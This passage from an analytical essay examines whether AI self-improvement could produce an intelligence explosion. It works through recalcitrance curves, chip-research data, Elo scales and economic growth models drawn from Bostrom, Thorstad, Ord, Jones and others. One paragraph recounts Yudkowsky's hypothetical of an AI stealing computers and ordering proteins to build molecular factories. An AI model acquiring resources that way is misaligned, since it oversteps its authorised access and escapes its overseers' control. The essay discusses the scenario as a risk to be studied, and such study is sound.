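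Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends the same cluster can run many copies. This is one kind of hardware overhang under the definition that AI Impacts uses. But companies can do this with every model they train, including those below human level, so the number of copies would not jump at human level, although each copy would be worth more.

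### Returns on reinvested cognition

The objection applies to reserves that developers can use before human level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) bases his case on a process that could continue past that level. A system uses its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These make it more intelligent, and it reinvests the gain. He calls the size of the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

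Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. If each step up in intelligence required exponentially more work from natural selection, the later step should have taken much longer. People then invented agriculture, science and computers, and each invention helped them make others. But they could not use these inventions to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic algorithms of thought. An AI could make all these changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than that of human civilisation.

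He calls this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work evolution did, since selection for intelligence may have been stronger in some periods than in others. Natural selection is also very different from engineering. Even if the comparison holds, it suggests only that difficulty did not rise steeply over that range of ability. It does not show that difficulty fell, as the 18-month example requires, or that the pattern continues far above human level.

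Yudkowsky describes two alternatives to an intelligence explosion. In an "intelligence fizzle", useful work rises only with the logarithm of effort. If 1,000 units of effort yield a gain of 6.91 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding that gain to the original effort raises the yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough to sustain exponential growth, as they have been in the world economy. One AI makes little difference among more than seven billion people, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky roughly attributes this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually double every one to twelve months.

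In the explosive case, the AI begins by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing computers. By the time these gains run out, it is intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and then builds much faster processors. This is a possible answer to the objection about one-off gains, provided each gain is large enough for the AI to reach the next before growth stalls. Yudkowsky treats the question as open and says that nobody has a strong grasp of how difficult it is to improve a general AI.

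He also uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, to show what high returns mean. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The pile had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, so every 10,000 neutrons led on average to 10,006 in the next round. Its output doubled every two minutes, because some of the neutrons needed to sustain the reaction emerged only after a delay. If the reaction hadn't needed those delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same factor. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on both the size of each gain and how long it took to produce the next.

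### Three feedback loops and their delays

Davidson and colleagues divide AI's possible contribution to its own progress into three loops, according to what the AI improves. Each loop is a continuing process, so it could keep producing gains after a project had used up any idle hardware or unread text.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new leading model |
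| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build new factories |

In the software loop, AI systems would take over research and engineering at AI companies, find better training methods, and use them to build AI systems that are better at research. Some improvements don't require the three months of training, because engineers can add them to an existing model. These changes sometimes take only a day to make and test, but Davidson and colleagues expect them to run into diminishing returns, after which training time would limit the speed of progress.

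In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes TSMC's machines. Better chips increase AI capability even if the software stays the same, and they let more AI researchers work at once. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so the factories might need roughly a year to make as many chips as they had made in all previous years. New manufacturing methods would add further delay.

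The chip production loop also requires physical work. Robots would have to mine and transport raw materials, and build and run the factories. The additional chips would then be used to train better AI systems, which would design better robots.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate their own training data and observe their own staff at work. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to their apprentices. Chip production would come last because it involves varied physical tasks and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. Each loop would probably continue when the next one started, so software progress that had slowed might pick up again when better chips opened up new possibilities.

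A takeoff could therefore have several shapes. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves quickly until it has multiplied effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) by about a thousand, and then slows. Growth from chips starts later, slowly at first, and eventually becomes very fast. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate, so it accelerates only once robots build factories. In the "rapid" scenario, software multiplies effective computing power by a million or more within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the other two feedback loops.

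Bostrom also expects superintelligence to shorten the time needed to build new factories and develop better chips. But a project that wants to reach superintelligence before those factories exist must rely on better software and chips it can already buy.

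## Whether the history of computing shows falling recalcitrance

Bostrom bases his claim that recalcitrance keeps falling on the historical premise that roughly constant effort has doubled capability every 18 months. If that is right, his example merely continues a decades-old trend.

Thorstad argues that research effort was never constant and that computers have not become twice as capable every 18 months. The first objection is correct, but it weakens the model less than he thinks, because the research needed to add one more transistor to a chip still fell enormously. The second depends on the unit used to measure capability, and much of the disagreement is about which unit to use.

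### The research behind Moore's law

Moore's law, in its original form, concerns the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a computer chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues asked how much research it took to sustain this growth. They were testing the assumption, common in theories of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a fixed percentage rate. Bostrom makes the same assumption when he supposes that constant effort produces a constant doubling time.

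Their test divides a technology's yearly percentage growth by the number of people working on it. The result, which they call research productivity, should stay constant if the assumption is true. For Moore's law, they assumed steady growth of 35 per cent a year, the continuous rate that doubles a quantity in two years. To count researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Better researchers cost more, so they count for more, which makes the measure close to Bostrom's "quality-weighted design effort".

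Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also reported a more than 18-fold increase in research effort in the 2020 journal version of their paper.

The figure depends on which research is counted. Many of these firms also worked on products unrelated to denser chips. Semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 per cent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's spending was relevant, their estimate of the increase fell to eightfold. A broader count raised it to 26-fold. Intel's own effort rose about 350-fold, but the company did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so much of that rise reflects the company's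 growth.

Gaps in the early records would make research effort appear to have grown more than it did, which would exaggerate the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent this by including once-important firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Help from other sciences makes the fall look smaller than it was, because a discovery in materials science that improves chips makes chip researchers look more productive than they are.

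Some of the extra researchers may also have duplicated one another's work, in which case part of the 18-fold increase reflects duplication rather than harder problems. Bloom and colleagues check their results by assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by only 68 per cent. Under that assumption, useful effort still rises about ninefold.

An OECD essay reviews the debate that followed and finds considerable agreement that steady percentage gains have tended to require more and more research. The essay adds that this is true when one measures progress "in a particular way", which matters a great deal for Bostrom's model.

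If the difficulty of improving a chip depends only on how many transistors it already has, the same figures imply that transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, instead of 3 million-fold, had research stayed at its 1971 level. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. Bostrom's premise of steady doubling under constant effort is therefore wrong for chips. His 18-month doubling time also includes software, which would have had to double capability every six years to shorten hardware's two-year doubling time to 18 months.

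### Eighteen times harder or 165,000 times easier

Thorstad concludes from the 18-fold increase that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, and that the recalcitrance of intelligence must have risen even more. He argues that using machines as researchers would not solve the problem, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. He allows that machines might cope better than people with the growing body of knowledge, which is one cause of the decline in research productivity.

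But the 18-fold increase is in the effort needed for a given percentage gain, whereas Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit. Over 43 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by 2^21.5, or about 3 million. Suppose the first chip has 1,000 transistors and adding another 1,000 takes one unit of effort. At the end of the period the chip has about 3 billion, and doubling them takes 18 units of effort but adds another 3 billion. Each additional transistor then takes about 1/165,000 as much effort as at the start.

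Proportional recalcitrance therefore rose 18-fold while recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell 165,000-fold. To compare this with his assumption, we can write recalcitrance as proportional to I^(−s), where I is the number of transistors and s is the steepness of the fall. Bostrom's curve has s = 1, so each doubling takes the same effort. If s were 0, each additional transistor would take the same effort as the last. For chips, s is about 0.8.

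| Research counted | Effort for a given percentage gain | Effort for one more transistor | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 times higher | 165,000 times lower | 0.81 |
| Lowest estimate for the industry | 8 times higher | 370,000 times lower | 0.86 |
| Highest estimate for the industry | 26 times higher | 114,000 times lower | 0.78 |
| Intel alone | 347 times higher | 8,500 times lower | 0.61 |

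The first column of results comes from Bloom and colleagues, and the other two follow from it by arithmetic. The fall doesn't depend on a precise count of researchers, because s would be zero only if research effort had risen 3 million-fold, and even the count for Intel alone rose by far less.

This slightly flatter curve makes little difference to Bostrom's example. If recalcitrance falls with s = 0.81 after the crossover, and everything else stays the same, the formula reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18. Any value of s above zero produces a singularity as long as the system's effort rises in proportion to its capability. Thorstad writes that with the historical evidence corrected, Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth. That does not follow from the chip record alone, because he also has to show that capability rises much more slowly than the number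 of transistors.

Jaime Sevilla made a similar objection in the comments on *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper. He pointed out that economic models can produce hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns to research, if AI can do most kinds of work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome all five. He has a point about the burden of proof, since a curve that fits 43 years of chip-making may not fit the next 43, let alone the improvement of minds. But his paper uses the chip record as evidence against Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance falls, when the record supports that claim if measured in Bostrom's units.

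Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For medicine, they instead count the years of life that research saves, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. If they had measured progress in chips the same way, by the number of transistors added, research productivity would have risen steeply.

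Their medical results also include a period when progress became easier. Years of life saved per publication on cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. This resembles Bostrom's jigsaw, in which difficulty can switch between rising and falling. A single value of s for a long period would hide such a change.

### What ten times the computing power buys

A chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as capable in any sense that matters. Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who measures intelligence by transistors must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period. He asks such people to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why a machine with more of it should be proportionally better at designing other machines.

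For evidence about performance, he relies on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which collects records from five fields and, in each, compares the systems' performance with the computing power they used.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
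| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | A third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory drilling | 43 percentage points | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power produces the same absolute gain. In chess, it adds 242 rating points, so a thousandfold increase adds 726. Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady improvement in these fields depends on exponential growth in computing power. In chess, this is because each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must examine. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

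The evidence is much better for weather forecasting than for protein folding or oil exploration. Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the computing power for only five systems. They intended to study four oil companies but had usable data only for BP. BP's figure also excludes a downward trend in its success rate, which fell as the company used up the easier sites. For weather, the average error in American three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and forecasters can test whether more computing power would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours.

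It's hard to separate the effects of hardware and software, because both improved over the same years and programs that use more computing power often have better algorithms too. Thompson and colleagues mention a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on one ordinary 1994 computer, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him a few years later. The 88 per cent in the table therefore can't be the share of progress that hardware alone produced. The 242 points are probably roughly right, though, since Deep Blue's engineers expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed.

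Thorstad concludes from these results that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in performance on almost any measure. He adds that language models follow a similar pattern, since their prediction errors shrink only as a power of the data and computation used to train them. He invites defenders of the singularity to propose a measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, and says nobody has offered a plausible one.

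### Ratings that are already logarithms

Two of the five measures are Elo ratings, and Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these are logarithms of a player's strength, adjusted to match an older rating system. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one will beat the other, so a player of strength 4 wins four games for every one lost to a player of strength 1. Because the rating is logarithmic, adding points to it multiplies the player's strength.

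On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The 242 points that a chess program gains from ten times the computing power therefore multiply its odds against any fixed opponent by about four, and a hundredfold increase in computing power multiplies them by about 16. If performance is measured by these odds, it rises roughly as the 0.6 power of computing power, which is slower than linear growth but much faster than logarithmic growth.

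Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs improved linearly between 1957 and 2019, gaining 37.6 Elo points a year. The same record means that their strength doubled every 3.2 years for six decades. Thorstad cites this record as evidence against an exponential measure of progress, but the doubling is the kind of exponential measure he asked for.

Thompson and colleagues also tried modeling performance as a power law in computing power, and their exponent for chess was only 0.05. But they fitted the power law to ratings, which have an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent without changing the predicted result of any game. An exponent calculated from strengths does not have this problem.

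This does not show that strength, rather than the rating, is the correct measure. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as exponential or linear, or whether the question has an answer. The other three fields do not offer the same alternative measure. A forecasting error in degrees, for example, is not the logarithm of any obvious quantity, and it cannot fall below zero. On the straight line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, the three-day error would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases in computing power, so the trend must flatten before then.

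Recalcitrance also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose we measure a system's capability either by its number of transistors, I, or by the number of times I has doubled, J, which is the base-2 logarithm of I. When I goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, J goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. Under Bostrom's premise, constant effort doubles I every 18 months, so J rises by one every 18 months. Recalcitrance therefore falls when measured with I, since each new unit takes less effort than the last, but stays constant when measured with J.

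Over the actual history of chips, effort per transistor fell 165,000-fold while effort per doubling rose 18-fold, so the two measures give opposite directions for recalcitrance. Thorstad could say that recalcitrance rose if he chose J as the measure of capability. But he would need a reason for choosing it, and he would have to restate the rest of Bostrom's model in the new units.

### Why a singularity survives the change of scale

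Switching from I to J removes the singularity only if one changes the measure of capability without changing the rule for effort to match. The switch may seem to remove it because a flat recalcitrance curve produced only exponential growth in Bostrom's model. Bostrom assumes that the system's effort equals I, so a system with I = 1,024 has J = 10 and still has an effort of 1,024. Setting its effort to 10 would make it do about a hundredth of the research, which is a new assumption about the machine that a change of units should not introduce.

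If the rule for effort is translated correctly, both scales reach infinity on the same date, because a logarithm has no upper limit. In the hyperbolic example, infinitely many doublings fit within two years. The logarithm, J, rises by only one with each doubling, far more slowly than the original quantity, but it still passes every number before the two years are up.

Ord generalizes this result. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. Similar measures either both have a singularity or both lack one. The result doesn't extend to weaker claims about acceleration. If capability squares itself every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, it grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm to base 2 goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth. Two people using these two measures could therefore disagree about whether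 progress was speeding up in percentage terms and still agree about whether it was heading for a singularity.

Thorstad's argument is stronger as a claim about research than as a claim about scale. Each tenfold increase in computing power may add only a fixed amount to a machine's research output, just as it adds a fixed number of points to a chess program's rating. The system's effort would then rise with the logarithm of I. On Bostrom's curve, growth would still be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity. On the flatter curve from the chip record, growth would eventually become slower than exponential. If research output instead rose as the 0.6 power of computing power, as chess strength does, the formula would have a singularity on either curve.

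Results from board games and weather forecasting can't settle which of these is closest to the truth, because nobody has shown that research output follows any of them. The results also leave out an important use of hardware, which is running more copies of the same system. A project with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many copies, each working on a different problem, but a rating measures only how well one copy plays.

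The choice of scale also affects how large a finite explosion seems, since a thousandfold rise in I is only ten steps in J. The practical question is what a system can do after those ten steps that it couldn't do before. We can't answer it from Ord's result or from either scale alone.

### When the measure becomes infinite but ability does not

Some pairs of measures are not similar in Ord's sense, because one can rise forever while the other approaches a limit. His example is reliability. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right makes one mistake in every ten tasks, on average, and a system that gets 99 per cent right makes one in every hundred. If a system reaches 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite. A plot of that number would show a singularity, while a plot of the percentage of correct answers would show a curve reaching 100.

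Ord compares this with a confusion in the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and was not physical. They could not remove the infinity at the centre by changing coordinates. A singularity in a measure of AI could be like the one at the horizon, a result of the measure chosen.

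METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a widely used measure called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve routine professional work on a computer. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster, so they are another measure with the pattern that Thorstad said was missing.

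METR could not currently observe a time horizon going to infinity because, as Ord reported in 2026, its tasks take people no more than 16 hours, and METR says the present version of its test cannot estimate longer horizons. But Ord's main point would apply even if METR had unlimited longer tasks. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks of this kind, however long, but it might still be unable to learn from a few examples, keep learning as it worked, or think creatively. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

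A time horizon also measures duration, not speed, so Ord doubts that growth in it would rapidly shorten the time a system needs to produce its successor. Without that shortening, the feedback could not lead to a singularity.

Effective computing power might have the same limitation. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check. With unlimited computing power, such systems might solve every problem of that type and still perform poorly where nobody can write a clear test of success. Thorstad's objection would then hold under any change of scale. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, it still approaches infinity, only more slowly. But if intelligence stops rising at some point no matter how much computing power is added, a singularity in computing power does not produce one in intelligence.

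## What happens when improvement gets harder

Minds may be harder to improve than chips, so recalcitrance could fall more slowly than it did in chip-making, or rise. If it levels off, the singularity disappears, and each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. Each percentage gain can therefore become much harder to achieve without preventing an explosion.

### Dates for steeper and flatter curves

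As before, let recalcitrance be proportional to I^(−s), where s is the steepness of the fall. The outsiders carry on working, the system's effort equals its capability, and growth at the crossover is as fast as in the 18-month example. The rate equation becomes

dI/dt = k × I^s × (1 + I)

where k is still 3.85 per cent a month. At the crossover I = 1, so I^s is 1 whatever the value of s, and every curve starts at the same pace.

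To find the date of the singularity, divide each small gain by the rate at which the system makes it, and add up the resulting times from I = 1 to infinity:

t = (1/k) × ∫ dI / (I^s × (1 + I))

The integral equals 1 − ln 2 when s is 2, ln 2 when s is 1, and π/2 when s is 0.5. Dividing by k gives about 8, 18 and 41 months. When s is 0, the integral grows without limit, so there is no singularity. A singularity requires the integral to be finite, a requirement Ord calls the "blow-up condition". The table gives our results for these and other curves.

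| s | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half as much | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1 (Bostrom) | The same | 18 months | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 39 months | 41 months |
| 0.25 | 1.68 times | 72 months | 90 months |
| 0.1 | 1.87 times | 113 months | 244 months |
| 0 | Twice as much | 161 months | Never |
| −1 | Four times | about 2,100 years | Never |

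Near the threshold, knowing whether a curve has a singularity is little help in estimating how long a large but finite gain would take. The formula reaches infinity after 20 years with s at 0.1 and never does with s at 0, but a thousandfold gain takes nine and a half years with s at 0.1 and a little over 13 with s at 0. The difference between s = 1 and s = 0.1 matters much more to anyone living through it than the difference between s = 0.1 and s = 0, although the curves for s = 1 and s = 0.1 both have a singularity.

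A single value of s also assumes that the curve keeps the same shape throughout, whereas Bostrom's jigsaw has a slow middle. Suppose that recalcitrance is ten times higher than in his example while capability rises from 2 to 4, and unchanged elsewhere. That doubling takes 47 months instead of 4.7, and the singularity comes after about 61 months instead of 18. If recalcitrance were a thousand times higher over the same stretch, the doubling would take almost 400 years. The formula would still have a singularity, because Ord's condition depends on the total time for the whole climb, but it would come long after everyone alive at the crossover had died.

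Exponential growth requires s to be exactly zero, which is why economists call it a "knife-edge" case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* drops the assumption of a power law and finds a zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth. If the rate of improvement is proportional to I × log I, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance then falls as 1/log I. It halves as capability goes from 10 to 100, and doesn't halve again until capability reaches 10,000. Ord thinks this could happen if I were the number of AI researchers and each one benefited slightly from the work of the others. He also says the zone is narrow, since a modest rise in difficulty would push growth out of it.

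### Recalcitrance that rises in a straight line

Benthall considers a much less favourable curve, on which recalcitrance rises in a straight line as capability rises. The system's effort also rises in a straight line, and outsiders contribute a fixed amount:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

Here aI is the system's effort and b is the outsiders'. The rising part of recalcitrance is cI, and d is the part that stays fixed. Once I is large, b and d hardly matter and the rate approaches a/c. The system puts in ever more effort, but each unit of capability takes proportionally more, so it gains the same number of units every month. Growth is linear, and Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion.

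The last row of the table shows this model with d set to zero and the usual starting rate. The first doubling takes 15 months, the second 39 and the third 89. The rising difficulty cancels almost all of the system's contribution, so a thousandfold gain takes about 2,100 years, nearly the same as when outsiders work alone on a system whose recalcitrance never changes.

Benthall writes that the rate approaches a/c "from below", but this is true only if a × d is greater than b × c. With d at zero, the rate starts at twice its limit and falls towards it. The result also depends heavily on what share of recalcitrance rises with capability. If a tenth rises in proportion to capability and the rest stays fixed, a thousandfold gain takes about 230 years. If a hundredth does, the gain takes 35 years, and most of the growth looks exponential.

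His general reason for expecting a rise is that a system would make the improvements that are easiest to find first, and then have to search harder for the rest. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how steep the rise in difficulty would be. On Benthall's curve with d at zero, every doubling takes four times as much effort as the last. If chips had followed that curve, the research needed to sustain Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 would have risen about 9 trillion-fold, but the estimate from the industry's history is 18-fold. The easiest discoveries in chip-making presumably came first too, so a harder search doesn't have to produce anything like a linear rise in recalcitrance.

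Benthall's more specific argument concerns prediction. He conjectures that a system can't become more intelligent in some domain without getting better at predicting what happens in it. He then models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (its prior) and revises these probabilities as data come in. Such a system could improve in four ways:

| What the system improves | Limit on improvement | Benthall's estimate of recalcitrance |
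|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | The maximum speed of its hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite throughout |
| Data | None | Unknown |

The limits on accuracy and speed show where improvement must end, but they don't show how hard it is before then. A program that runs at one per cent of the best possible speed on its hardware can still become a hundred times faster. To rule out an explosion, Benthall would have to show that systems at the crossover are close to these limits, and he doesn't estimate how close they are. He also acknowledges that better hardware would raise the limit on speed, and Bostrom's project can buy hardware.

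Benthall's argument about the prior is largely a matter of definition. The prior is whatever the system has not learned from data, so a system that changed its prior intelligently would be learning from data. But engineers often redesign a learning program after seeing how earlier versions performed, which in effect gives the new program a better prior. A system could do the same for its successor, using experiments on small models. Benthall can count the results of those experiments as data, but then his conclusion depends on the one row where he lists the recalcitrance as unknown.

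Benthall's paper gives good reason to think that a program without access to new hardware or data would soon stop improving, but it does not show that recalcitrance is "prohibitively high" for an AI company with a data centre. Benthall himself says the argument is not decisive.

### The economists' version

Economists have studied the same problem for technology in general. The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who was trying to explain why the growth models of the time disagreed with the record of industrialised countries. Those models implied that a larger research effort would make the economy grow faster, and the record did not show that. In the form that Ord uses, his equation is

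dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of useful research, but if λ is 0.4, it adds only 32 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is zero, the same amount of useful research always produces the same percentage gain in A. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as much useful research as the last.

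Jones's equation has the same structure as Bostrom's. Optimisation power is L^λ, and recalcitrance is whatever divides it, so R is proportional to 1/A^(1−β). Comparing this with I^(−s) gives

s = 1 − β

Bostrom's example is the case where β = 0 and λ = 1. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1, and Benthall's straight line, with d = 0, corresponds to β = 2.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, percentage growth keeps slowing. Steady growth requires the number of researchers, L, to keep rising so that L^λ makes up for the increasing difficulty. If L grows by n per cent a year, technology, A, can grow steadily by (λ/β) × n per cent. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, one per cent more researchers each year will sustain two per cent growth in technology. This is why Jones found that long-run growth depends on population growth.

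Machines change this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run it. If software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, then L = C × A. With C fixed, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. That is the same as requiring r to be above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it falls short of that. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is the same.)

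Humanity may already have been through a weaker version of this loop. Ord describes 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the last million years population grew faster when there were more people. In Kremer's model, more people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology supported more people, so growth was hyperbolic. The loop depended on better technology leading to more people, but population growth has slowed since the twentieth century even though technology has kept advancing.

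Ord points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the company gets more and more researchers of the same ability. He thinks this might make the model a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### How ideas can get harder to find while growth speeds up

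Suppose a company's AI researchers take a year to double the efficiency of their own software, λ is 1, and the number of researchers doubles each time the efficiency does. The table shows how long each later doubling takes for three values of β.

| Efficiency at the start | Researchers | Doubling time, β = 0.5 | Doubling time, β = 1 | Doubling time, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
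| 2 | 2 | 0.71 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| 8 | 8 | 0.35 years | 1 year | 8 years |

When β is 0.5, the fourth doubling takes 2.8 times as much work as the first, but eight times as many researchers are doing it, so it takes about a third as long. All the doublings together take 3.4 years. An economist who divided each year's percentage growth by the number of researchers would correctly find that research productivity was falling throughout the explosion.

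For Moore's law, research rose 18-fold over 21.5 doublings of the transistor count, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. With λ at 1, the loop stops accelerating only if each doubling takes at least 100 per cent more.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a simple way to measure r without knowing λ and β separately, by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research going into it. Over the period of the chip record, this gives an r of about 5. For AI software, *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation might affect the economy, uses a value of 1.25, which is far closer to the threshold.

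The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but measuring r does not show how fast it accelerates, because that depends on λ − β. *GATE* sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which makes r 1.25. If machines do all the research, each doubling then takes 95 per cent as long as the one before, and the time to the singularity is about 18 times the length of the first doubling. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.25, but each doubling would take 87 per cent as long as the one before, and the time to the singularity would be less than eight times the length of the first doubling.

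The threshold can also be used to work out when acceleration would begin if the number of human researchers stayed constant. A one per cent rise in A makes further percentage gains β per cent harder, but it also expands the machine part of the research workforce by one per cent. If machines do half the research, the whole workforce grows by half a per cent and useful effort by half of λ per cent. Growth therefore speeds up only once the machines' share of the research exceeds β/λ, or 1/r. That share is a fifth if r is 5 and four fifths if r is 1.25. It coincides with the crossover only if r is 2. If r is below 1, growth never speeds up, because the machines' share would have to exceed 100 per cent.

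*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows that if capability, I, always grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, for some p above 1, it must reach infinity in finite time. Starting from I = 1, this happens no later than 1/(a × (p − 1)). To look for acceleration in data, the paper proposes estimating p by plotting the logarithm of the rate of progress against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope over a moving window of recent results. A slope reliably above 1 would mean that progress was speeding up in percentage terms. In Bostrom's example, the slope is 1.5 at the crossover and rises towards 2.

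The slope could also exceed 1 because a company had hired more people or bought more computers, which would not show that the machines' own contribution was large enough. The slope depends on the scale used for capability, since percentage growth can accelerate on one scale but not on another. A slope above 1 today would be poor evidence of the slope at a thousand times today's capability, because β can change as capability rises.

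### The objection from diminishing returns and a reply

In a summary of Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Nicholas Kruus divides the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks into three claims. The first is that machines become able to increase their own intelligence. The second is that their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. The third is that this growth causes a sharp break in human history. The objection that good ideas get harder to find applies to the second claim.

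To refute that claim within Jones's model, Thorstad would need evidence that β is at least as large as λ. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, and the chip record gives a β far below λ. He could still argue that improving minds is much harder than improving chips, or that machines' useful research would grow more slowly than their capability. Either could bring the loop below the threshold, but each is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

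In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who described the three feedback loops in software and chips, reply to recent critics of the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it, and is less vulnerable to the usual objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

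Their model includes a parameter, γ, for how fast the AI research workforce grows with effective computing power. By default they set γ to 1, so that doubling one doubles the other. Putting γ into Jones's equation changes the condition for hyperbolic growth to

λ × γ > β

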